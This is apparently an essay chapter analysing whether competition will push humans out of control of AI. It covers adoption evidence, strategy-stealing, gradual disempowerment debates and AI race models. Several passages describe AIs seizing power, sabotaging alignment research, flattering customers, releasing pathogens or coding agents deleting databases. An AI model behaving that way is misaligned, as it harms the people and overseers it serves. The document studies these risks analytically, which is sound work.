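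The individual steps toward handing over control are already familiar. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies of how people supervise AI. Experienced programmers overseeing coding agents treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These are sensible ways to save time, but each one removes a little human review. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises a newspaper article in which Duvenaud predicts that companies will freeze hiring because they expect better AI workers next year. This is still a forecast, but it requires only ordinary caution about spending.

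Competitive displacement could begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, argues that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work drifts away from what people acting alone would value, the drift could spread even while people still hold every job.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the scenario is fantasy, but it leaves open where the pressure stops. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, has questioned in reply to Kulveit and colleagues whether the pressure extends to people's aims, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect human control to survive competition. A manager who drops a check after a year without errors may well restore it after an expensive mistake. To show that the later steps will follow the earlier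 ones, advocates need a reason why restoring the check gets harder. The tempo argument is their best candidate, because it implies that going back gets harder with every rival that has already stopped checking.

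## The case that human control survives competition

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades and through institutions that people ran. They dispute that removing human control gives AI systems a lasting performance advantage. They also argue that coordination is possible, because regulators have ended similar races before.

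### Why adoption is slow

AI progress has several stages, which people often treat as one. Researchers invent methods, developers turn them into products, people begin to use the products and, much later, organisations rebuild their work around them. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan said this last stage takes decades and has barely begun even in software. He compared it to the adoption of electric power. Factory owners who only replaced steam with electricity gained little. The large gains came some 40 years later, after owners had redesigned their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

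Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting outcomes such as crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which could help it flag cases that doctors already suspected.

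Hendrycks cites AlphaZero as an example of developers giving up understanding for performance, but Narayanan and Kapoor use it to show how unusual games are. AlphaZero needed only a few hours of practice, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because letting them learn by crashing would have been too dangerous.

Slow adoption gives customers, courts and regulators time to react before careless firms dominate a trade. But slow adoption alone does not keep people in charge, since electrification was slow and still reached almost every factory. The case also needs a reason why firms would want to keep people in control.

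### Cheaper kinds of control

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2025 essay that if a person has to approve every AI decision, either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. But they regard approval of every decision as an extreme form of control. Firms can also audit a system periodically, limit the data and tools it can reach, have it refer uncertain cases to a person, or install circuit breakers that stop it at a set threshold. In nuclear reactors, automatic equipment handles events that happen too fast for people, who still control the system as a whole.

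Suppose the freight broker Birch sends most quotes immediately and holds only the oddest tenth for its employee to review. Review now costs an average of $1 a quote instead of $10. If the system makes one error in 200 quotes, and the held quotes contain four-fifths of the errors, the errors Birch misses cost it another $1 a quote. Alder, which checks nothing, loses $5 a quote, so Birch is $3 a quote ahead. That advantage disappears if the held quotes contain only a fifth of the errors, so it depends on how well Birch chooses which quotes to hold.

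Narayanan and Kapoor go further and predict that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They expect people to stay in control mainly because of market forces, with regulation adding to the pressure. This assumes that AI acting alone will not greatly outperform people who use AI. They accept that chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess machine can hardly do better than defer to it. They think few real tasks are like chess, because few depend so heavily on fast calculation. If many were, people would add little by checking the work, though they could still decide what it was for.

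They also expect control to become a larger part of most jobs. Factory workers once did the physical work and now mostly monitor, program and repair machines. In the keynote, Narayanan compares the change to fitting a rowing boat with an engine. The crew stop rowing, and specialised jobs appear for deciding where the boat should go and getting it there.

Software development is the best available test of the displacement argument, because programmers adopted AI agents quickly and faced few regulations. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for the result. They cite a study of 100,000 GitHub developers in which AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but releases by only 30 percent. They conclude that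 deciding and delivering still depend on people, and that better models alone will not change this.

The study is good evidence that people still matter in software, but it also suggests how much a company could gain by doing without them. If human work is the reason eight times the code yields only 1.3 times the releases, a firm that could safely remove the people would far outperform its competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that firms cannot safely remove them. In a dataset from open-source developers who volunteered to log their sessions, barely supervised changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human-only work. The researchers caution that the volunteers may not be typical.

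### Races that regulators can stop

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that firms race to the bottom on safety, and cite American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation as examples. Companies there could leave the costs of accidents to others, and customers and workers could not easily judge the danger in advance. The races ended when regulators used inspections, standards and liability to make companies bear those costs. Marx gives a similar history of the Factory Acts, where a law worked after private agreement had failed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI races to differ by sector, so each sector's regulator can deal with its own. They think self-driving cars already show that safety is good for business, since the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise.

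They think countries have even less reason to compete by cutting safety in civilian uses. A company can often leave others to bear the harm from an accident, but a government that allows careless AI in its hospitals mostly harms its own patients. They compare AI with nuclear technology. States raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power, where accidents hurt people nearby and the backlash in many countries severely limited the industry.

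The history of nuclear power is a difficulty for Dafoe's claim that competition forces everyone to hand control to AI. Nuclear power offered economic advantages, and many countries turned it down or cut it back anyway. But they could burn coal or gas instead, and a country that holds back on AI may find no such substitute. Accidents can also do harm across borders, as in 1986, when fallout from the Chernobyl reactor spread across Europe.

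The comparison also leaves out the gains from winning. A government might accept more accidents at home if it expected a large enough prize. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that this could happen in a conflict between great powers, but in 2025 they saw no sign of it, because talk of a race between the United States and China was about building models rather than using them hastily. That talk has since grown louder. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", as Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*. The remark still concerns who develops the technology, so it does not show that any country has relaxed safety in its hospitals or airlines.

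Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also concede that markets and regulators failed with social media, where TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. They explain that people know which company to blame after a transport crash, while researchers still dispute what harm a social media feed does. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. This concession matters here because a gradual loss of human control would seldom produce anything as obvious as a crash.

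They also say that very rapid adoption would weaken their case, because regulators might act too late. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems start to improve themselves.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, accepts that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to adapt. It calls on governments to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. But it also acknowledges that decades of accumulated procedure have left the American government bad at ordinary policymaking. This weakens both the proposal for stronger defences and the case for sector regulation, since both need competent government.

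### How the expectations have fared

By late 2026, the economic expectations had held up best. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of American software engineers was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would expect without AI. New York State asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. These figures show that people still have jobs, but they are weaker evidence that people still have control, because an employee can keep her job and approve whatever the AI proposes.

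Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21 percent had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2 percent had made them because of AI already in use. They blame misleading stories about what AI can do. The survey result counts against the idea that superior AI-run firms are driving out the rest. But it is also evidence that executives will act on a gain before anyone has demonstrated it, which is consistent with the competitive-displacement argument where it relies on anticipation.

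The expectation about reliability has also held so far. Narayanan's team tested agents that three leading companies had released over about two years. He reported in the keynote that their accuracy had risen sharply, but their reliability by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes giving the same result each time, coping with small changes and failing in ways people can repair. He concluded that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work or run without people, but only two of the three at once. He said many companies that hurried to automate are now discovering the costs and legal liabilities. If so, over-delegation is correcting itself, although he did not say how many companies have pulled back.

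The authors were less accurate about the speed of adoption. In 2025 they saw no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. By June 2026 they were describing adoption in software engineering as "exceptionally rapid". Frontier developers such as Anthropic have adopted AI even further, for both writing and reviewing code.

Frontier developers are a problem for the view that the risks lie in deployment and that development is a separate, less worrying matter. A company that uses agents to build its next model is developing and deploying AI at the same time. It can redesign its own work as soon as the agents are good enough, without waiting for hospitals to reorganise or customers to change their habits, and it may profit from doing so before its competitors.

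Narayanan and Kapoor think that research will still need people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. They gave agents open-ended research problems in machine learning, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. This is useful evidence about the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the test with newer ones. But the share of Anthropic's research that Claude already leads suggests that companies will delegate a good deal before agents can do a whole project well.

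Nobody knows how much high-stakes work poorly supervised AI already does elsewhere, and Narayanan and Kapoor call this one of the most critical gaps in the data. They regard the viral reports of coding agents deleting company databases as "man bites dog" stories, which spread because such carelessness is rare. They may be right about deleted databases, which people notice immediately. But slightly worse decisions about loans or insurance claims could happen thousands of times without becoming news.

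### A prediction and a demand

Some critics say firms will not keep paying people to stay in control once AI no longer needs them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even if the technical obstacles go away, societies can still choose to hold people accountable through law and professional norms. In the keynote, Narayanan rejected the idea that AI will inevitably own and run companies. He said such a future would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government even if the AI behaved well, and that preventing it would take policy and politics.

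This part of the reply is a demand as much as a prediction, and the 2025 essay also presented its view as both. The demand brings the reply closer to the position of Hendrycks and Aguirre, who want legal limits too. The remaining disagreement is about whether such rules would hold once breaking them became very profitable. Market forces would no longer help then, because the firm without human control really would be doing better.

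Narayanan also described the temptation in his own work. AI companies want people to give an agent a task without checking how it does it, and he considers this a trap that would gradually lead people to lose control. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working, and tries to master a task himself before using AI for it. A professor may have time for that, but a freight broker with thin margins might lose business to a competitor who skipped the ten hours.

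### Where the two cases part

Much of the disagreement depends on how much errors cost. At Birch's original costs, approving every quote pays for itself if the system makes more than one error in 100. Hendrycks expects errors to become rare enough for companies to stop checking, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect reliability to improve slowly where it matters most. Better AI may not settle the disagreement, because firms tend to give a more reliable system bigger jobs, and a rare error in a big job can cost more than frequent errors in small ones.

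It also matters who pays for the errors. Suppose the system gets one quote in 50 wrong, but shippers absorb $800 of each $1,000 loss. Alder now loses an average of only $4 a quote and is $6 ahead of Birch, while its customers lose $16. They would leave if they could trace the losses to Alder's lack of an approver, and a regulator could make Alder pay. If neither happens, competition rewards the broker that does more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest where damage is quick, visible and easy to trace.

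The remaining difference is how quickly AI is adopted compared with how quickly rules are made. Parliament took 17 years to make its limits on factory hours easy to enforce. A similar delay would be tolerable if AI took several decades to spread, but coding agents became part of ordinary software work within a year or two. Software may be a special case, since programmers can test a change before release and often undo it afterwards, which surgeons cannot do. Handling freight quotes, insurance claims and job applications falls somewhere between software and surgery. These tasks are cheap to automate, and people harmed by a mistake may never find out that a machine made it.

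## Whether competition takes over aims or only execution

On a third view, competition can push people out of execution, perhaps all of it, but not out of setting goals. Alder's owner could let an AI run the whole brokerage, from the quotes to the hiring, and stop checking its work. If the AI is trying to make money for her, she still decides what the money is for. A rival gains no advantage over her if its AI keeps the profits for itself.

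Keeping control of aims while delegating execution to an AI depends on the AI working for its owner. An *aligned* AI tries to do what the people it works for want, and an *unaligned* or *misaligned* one pursues something else. Much of the disagreement is about whether competition alone could still make people with aligned AI lose control of aims.

### Borrowing a rival's strategy

Christiano set out the most developed argument for this position in 2019 as the "strategy-stealing assumption". The name comes from a proof about two-player games in which both sides have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. The proof shows that the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

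Christiano's assumption is roughly that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of *flexible influence*, meaning influence that is useful for many goals.

On this account, an unaligned AI would first need money, computing power, energy and protection from attack to achieve its particular goal. People need the same things whatever their goals. If they have an equally capable AI that is loyal to them, they can ask it for the plan a rival AI would follow in their position, follow that plan, and specify later what the resources are for. They can therefore leave their aims open during the contest without falling behind, so an AI that sets its own goals has no performance advantage over people who set theirs.

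Suppose people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. The people can split into 99 groups with 1 percent each, and every group can copy whatever the AI does. All 100 players then have the same resources and strategy, so each can expect 1 percent of the eventual influence, and the people together can expect 99 percent. They could do even better by cooperating, for example to shut the AI down.

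The 99 percent is an average for people as a whole. One player could end up with nearly everything. That player would be a human group 99 times in 100, but the other 98 human groups would have lost. The argument is therefore compatible with a few people ruling everyone else.

Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for judging whether a particular way of aligning AI would turn out well, not as a fact. He was interested in how the assumption could fail.

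### Where the copying breaks down

The most obvious failure is that alignment may reduce performance, as Vinge argued in 1993. If developers can make an AI loyal only by making it slower or less capable, the 99 groups do not have the same strategies available as their rival, because the unaligned AI may find plans that the loyal ones cannot.

People are also fragile, since they need food, clean air and a tolerable temperature, and a rival can threaten or deceive them. An AI that did not care who survived could release a pathogen, and no human group could do the same without risking its own members. People would have to devote resources to defence, while the AI could devote its own to growth.

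People are also impatient, or at least care about things other than influence. Christiano gives an example in which an unaligned AI starts with 1 percent of the world's resources and devotes all of them to shaping the future, while people devote only a tenth of theirs. The AI ends up with about 10 percent of the influence. He regards this as a one-time loss, which a majority might partly recover by taxing savers.

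Some aims are also easier to pursue than others. A rival that wants as many data centres as possible gets closer to its final goal with each one it builds. People who want a good society but have not agreed on what that means have to keep resources in forms that can serve several purposes. Christiano also worried that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, which would advance its aims even though competition had not forced them to do so.

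Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised a harder problem in reply to Christiano. People often misjudge what would help them reach their own goals. An AI that respects those misjudgements will do worse in the long run than an unaligned AI that plans without interference, but if it overrides them, it no longer leaves the decisions to its user.

Christiano answered that he did not mean obedience to narrow instructions such as "start a car company". A user could ask for money and for continued control of the company that earned it, and leave the rest open. The AI would serve the preferences the user would hold after thinking them through. This keeps the AI competitive, but the AI must then predict what its user would conclude, which is close to choosing the aim.

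### Why the people at the top would hold on

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes published in 2025, Davidson considered the same question from the side of the people in charge and doubted that the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe would disempower everybody. He thought the convincing versions of their story "either rely on misalignment or result power concentration among humans".

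On the economy, he accepted that people would stop earning wages. But somebody would still own the companies and the computers, and he saw no competitive reason why the owners should be AI systems. A person could compete perfectly well by telling her AIs to make as much money as possible, without oversight, and then keeping the money. Even if AIs earned wages, developers could quickly run more copies, and competition between the copies would push wages down to the cost of running one, leaving the AIs nothing to save.

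Duvenaud objected that this argument proves too much. By the same logic no corporation could grow, because competition would drive its revenue down to its expenses. In practice some firms earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and build a lasting lead, and some AIs might do the same. Davidson conceded that wages would probably not fall to the limit, though he thought they might come close.

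Davidson's argument about states relied on how few people would have to be disempowered. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If their AI is aligned, these people can ask it whether their present course will lead them to lose power and get a truthful answer. So anyone who predicts that they will lose power has to explain why the pressure to compete is stronger than their wish to keep it. They are also few enough to make deals with one another, and they interact repeatedly. Davidson could not see how the process would disempower the American and Chinese leaders or the heads of the AI companies.

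He thought it coherent that all humans could lose power even after researchers had solved the technical problem of alignment, but guessed, without giving a calculation, that this was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His guess is also no comfort to most people, because humans would not count as having permanently stopped setting aims if a few dozen owners still set them and nearly everybody else had no say.

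Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting AI products for particular customers. In this scenario, the most competitive AIs are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. People who use them get ahead and come to believe whatever justifies using them, for instance that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as theirs. Companies stop selling AIs that tell unwelcome truths, because customers prefer flattery. In the end, an owner has to deploy AIs that take more than 99 percent of the value for their own purposes and leave her the rest.

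He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, partly because a middling degree of misalignment might not last. The scenario requires AIs that can win every market but can't fix their own faults, and companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on those faults for years. If those researchers were fairly well aligned, they would improve the next generation's alignment. If they were badly misaligned, the danger would be the more familiar one of AIs that sabotage the work or seize power.

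### Kings who kept the title

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online discussion of the paper, found it hard to tell whether the paper's concern was that some people might not get an AI loyal to them, or that people would lose control even if everybody had one.

Kulveit's reply to Davidson's notes comes closer to the second claim. He thinks the danger remains if *aligned* means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. In his view, alignment would remove the danger only if it meant something much more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

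Kulveit's main reason is that formal power, the legal right to decide, can separate from real power, the ability to determine what happens. Britain's tax authority, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and Kulveit traces it back through a chain of customs collectors to about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in what those collectors took and could spend the proceeds. The present king can do neither. Human control here means real power, so owners and presidents could lose it while keeping all their titles.

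Duvenaud drew the same comparison in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He feared that people would become the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they did not understand, with no assurance that anyone would respect their property. He expected politicians to rely on AI advisers until they mostly passed the advice along. He thought voters would probably like this at first because such politicians would do a better job.

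One commenter on Davidson's notes objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, and James II later lost his throne after trying the same. In France, Louis XVI defied his Assembly and was also executed. British kings gave up most of their remaining power peacefully only after these events. The commenter argued that, in the AI equivalent, AIs would take some countries by force, and other countries would then surrender to their own AIs without a fight.

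The objection is strong because Parliament wanted power for itself and raised an army to get it, whereas an AI that only wants to serve its owner has no motive to do either. The history of kings therefore fits a rising human faction, or a misaligned AI, better than it fits a gradual drift of control. The commenter did allow that power could also shift more quietly, since most of the best writers were commoners, and kings and nobles read them and were sometimes sincerely persuaded. But in both cases power passed to other people, so the example cannot show that people could lose power without anyone else gaining it.

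Duvenaud's other example from the interview is more useful. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and often knew the entrepreneurs, but they still missed most of the new wealth. In Christiano's terms, they had ample resources to copy a winning strategy and on the whole did not. Some did, like the Duke of Bridgewater, who built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his mines to Manchester. The strategy-stealing argument doesn't guarantee that people with the means to copy a strategy will want to, or will notice it in time. As Duvenaud understands it, though, the aristocrats became only slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer.

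Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would be loyal to. If it serves the state as an institution, the top officials may come to approve whatever it produces. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and citizens and officials would resist. Davidson asked in reply why the officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that really served the state would neglect the state's declared purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's view that institutions have interests separate from those of the people who run them has some support, since chief executives and prime ministers often do what their organisation requires. But a prime minister can still resign and publicly explain why.

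### Bad bargains and bad advice

David Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, disputed the assumption that self-interest protects the people at the top. He argued that a leader might knowingly accept a deal in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then takes over his domain. If enough leaders accept such deals, others have to match their short-term power or fall behind, even if they care about what happens later. Krueger also said that cooperation creates a gain with no obviously right way to divide it, so rivals who all want a deal can still fail to make one.

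In Krueger's example, no AI disobeys, and the leader gets exactly what he bargained for. But the example assumes that leaders care very little about the distant future. Davidson replied that a leader with an aligned AI would not need the bargain, because he could hand over control to an AI that would keep representing his interests. Krueger then gave what he called his true objection, that he expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI for technical reasons. Competition might prevent people from building aligned systems even if they know how.

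Duvenaud doubted that good advice would be enough, because leaders today can get excellent advisers and still regularly appoint or listen to bad ones. He called this pattern "conservation of wisdom", a name he credited to the researcher Steven Byrnes. An AI that gives people what they want will not supply judgement they lack and do not ask for. A leader who dislikes hearing that his plan is failing may choose an AI that does not tell him. This is plausible of many leaders, but Davidson's argument needs only some leaders to listen, unless those who ignore good advice then drive out those who take it.

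### How execution shades into aims

The third position depends on a workable line between execution and goal-setting. That line can blur even if a company's AI is aligned and no one intends to hand over control, as in the hypothetical case of a company called Cedar.

Cedar is a large freight company with an annual profit of $200 million. Its directors want it to prosper, and most also want it to keep serving the small towns where it started. They ask the AI for a long-term strategy. The AI drafts 40, scores each by its forecast profit over five years, and sends the board the best three. All three end service to the small towns. The ninth-best strategy would have kept that service at a cost of $8 million a year, but the directors never see it. They debate for a day and vote unanimously for one of the three.

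The board made the final choice, but the AI had already settled the question about the towns when it chose five-year profit as the measure for the shortlist. That is a sensible way to score a freight strategy, but it leaves out something the directors cared about. Christiano warned in *What failure looks like* that machines do better at goals people can measure. Screening makes this worse, because directors who see only the top-scoring strategies have no way to notice what the measure left out.

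The chosen strategy then leads to smaller aims. To carry it out, the AI signs ten-year leases on automated depots near the big cities. Each lease is ordinary execution, but with all of them signed, a board that wants to return to the small towns next year must pay for unused depots as well as for the return.

Over time the advice may also change what the directors want. The AI's briefings describe the small towns as legacy routes because its forecasts treat them that way, and new directors learn the business from the briefings. After ten years the board may no longer want to serve the towns, even though nobody has overruled it. Kulveit made a similar point about whole societies. He argued that culture largely forms people's preferences, which economists usually take as given, so whoever produces most of the culture greatly influences what consumers demand. Davidson replied that people would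 own and control the AIs that produce it. Cedar's shareholders also own its AI, but that did not lead anyone to read the briefings critically.

But Cedar's directors have remedies that might take only a day or two a year, far less time than having a person approve every quote. They can tell the AI to include the best plan that keeps the small towns, ask for the 37 plans it rejected, or get an AI from another supplier to criticise the shortlist. These steps work only if the directors remember what they had wanted before the first briefing.

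The $8 million a year is a different kind of cost. Cedar would pay it because it cares about the towns, whoever wrote the plans, just as a freight company with no AI pays it now. Under the third position, the directors could adopt the most profitable strategy and use the proceeds to pay another carrier to serve the towns, in the way that owners spend dividends on whatever they like. Cedar could not then spend that money on growth. This would give no edge to a rival whose owners also take dividends, but it would give one to a rival that reinvests everything, as an AI that values only growth would.

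### The price of keeping aims human

The disagreement is therefore about whether people who have already delegated execution still lose performance by choosing the aims themselves, and if so, how much. In an online debate about the paper, a defender proposed a test in which two groups compete for a week and only the more powerful survives. Group A asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible. Group B asks for the same thing, on condition that its humans remain in charge. The defender predicted that A would survive and that the humans in A would no longer be in power.

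A critic asked why only one group should survive, and whether B's disadvantage would be a single loss or one that recurred every week. He suggested a fairer comparison between two AI companies that start equal except for a random lead of up to three months, where one wants power for its AIs and the other wants it for its people. He thought the main disagreement was that the defender expected alignment to be a permanent disadvantage, while he expected it might require only a one-time loss. Neither estimated how large the disadvantage would be.

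A one-time loss of resources matters far less than a lasting loss of growth. Suppose again that people hold 99 percent of resources and an unaligned AI holds 1 percent. If people lose a tenth of their resources once to keep control of their aims, they still hold almost 99 percent of the total. If keeping control slows their growth so that the AI's resources grow 2 percent a year relative to theirs, the AI catches up in about 230 years. At 10 percent a year, it catches up in about 48.

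The defender had reason to expect the cost to recur, because every new model would need its own check. Even if developers knew how to build an aligned AI, checking that any particular one was aligned could remain very expensive, and people willing to skip the check would move ahead.

However, a delay that recurs with each new model does not necessarily grow. Suppose the check takes a month for each model, and two companies otherwise grow identically, doubling in size every year. The careful company does everything a month later than its rival, so it is always about 6 percent smaller. If customers choose among several suppliers, the careful company can last indefinitely. But if the first company to reach some capability can stop all the others, a month's delay could let the rival stop the careful company.

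## What models and experiments on races show

Several researchers have built mathematical models of rivals who can get ahead by being less careful, and two recent studies put people, and then AI models, into such a race. This work helps us judge whether the competitive-displacement argument holds even in theory, and under what conditions.

### The brokers' dilemma

The simplest model of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom police question separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. But both serve longer if both confess than if both keep quiet.

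The freight brokers can face the same problem. Suppose Alder and Birch each make $40 a quote before the costs of review and errors. As before, review costs $4 a quote in staff time, and without review, errors cost an average of $5 a quote. If only one broker reviews its quotes, it loses $6 of margin, which now goes to its faster rival. The table gives each broker's profit per quote.

| | Birch keeps review | Birch drops review |
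|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps review | Alder $36, Birch $36 | Alder $30, Birch $41 |
| Alder drops review | Alder $41, Birch $30 | Alder $35, Birch $35 |

If Birch keeps review, Alder makes $41 by dropping it and $36 by keeping it. If Birch drops review, Alder makes $35 by dropping it and $30 by keeping it. Alder gains $5 by dropping review in either case, and so does Birch. Both therefore drop it and make $35 each, $1 less than if both had kept it.

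This happens only at certain error rates. A broker gains by dropping review if errors cost it less than $10 a quote, which is the $4 of staff time plus the $6 of lost business. The two brokers together are better off without review only if errors cost less than $4 a quote, because the $6 just moves from one to the other. The dilemma therefore exists when the error rate is between one in 250 quotes and one in 100. Below that range both brokers are right to drop review, and above it a broker that keeps review does better than one that drops it.

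The brokers in this example also choose only once. Rivals who expect to deal with each other for years can sometimes keep cooperating by responding to each other's moves.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Unlike a broker in the example, who either reviews or does not, a laboratory can cut its precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

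A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s and the second team lets it win, the second team can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the second team has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, and it can then expect almost s − D. It has no reason to do this if

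s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of D/e, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as e.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. The second team can then expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win, and no more than 0.2 by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could expect 0.25 by letting it win but nearly 0.3 by overtaking. The safety of 0.4 matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for this case. If the second team's enmity were only 0.25, the leader could raise its safety to 0.8 without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

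The risk also depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or no one's. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, a team can gain more by cutting safety than by being skilful. The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5.

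| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win anyway, so it loses little by taking risks. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. The order of the last two rows can reverse when enmity is high. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

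Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

These results are less certain if "safety" means human control. In the model, a team that cuts safety loses nothing if it avoids a disaster, but a laboratory that lets AI agents choose its research goals has given up control even if nothing goes wrong. The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, so no team gains by causing one, whereas a broker can profit for years from quotes that nobody reviews. Teams choose their safety level only once, while a firm can drop a check and restore it months later. More human control also does not always mean more safety,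 since a tired reviewer can introduce errors.

A lead does help a laboratory keep humans in control. A laboratory that is far ahead, and whose rivals do not hate it, can take time for human review that a laboratory in a close race might feel it has to skip.

### When careless developers spread

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a rule against cutting corners would help. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who have done better rather than work out the best move. In their model, 100 virtual developers race in pairs. In every round a developer acts safely, which costs 1 unit, or unsafely, which costs nothing and makes it s times as fast. The two share a market worth 4 units a round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. An unsafe developer has a probability p of suffering a setback that wipes out everything it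 has earned. A monitor may also catch it in any round and take that round's income.

In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two developers can each expect half of it whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but unsafe developers get it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Two safe developers therefore earn more per round than two unsafe ones if 1 > s(1 − p), or equivalently if p > 1 − 1/s.

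Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if the risk is higher than that. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one. It gets its share s times as fast, but only with probability 1 − p. If both kinds of opponent are equally common, the safe developer does better only if 0.5 > 1.5s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

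When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Above a 78 percent risk of a setback, developers become safe without any rule. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads, so a rule helps. Below 33 percent, a rule forcing everyone to be safe would leave developers worse off on average, because they would give up speed to avoid a risk worth taking. The brokers' three ranges of error rates follow the same pattern.

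Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the racers earn. They also consider setbacks that hurt the other racers, but they leave out customers and bystanders. A regulator should therefore be cautious about the finding that safety rules can do harm. If an accident would mostly hurt people outside the race, a risk worth taking for the developers may not be worth taking for everyone else.

The length of the race also matters. When the prize is a million rounds away, each round's income matters more than the prize. Safe developers then do well, and so do developers who start safe and copy their rival's last move. In these long races, developers in the model can even be too cautious, and monitoring them less sometimes raises their earnings. President Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins describes a short race with one huge prize. Freight companies earn income every day, so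 their competition is closer to a long race.

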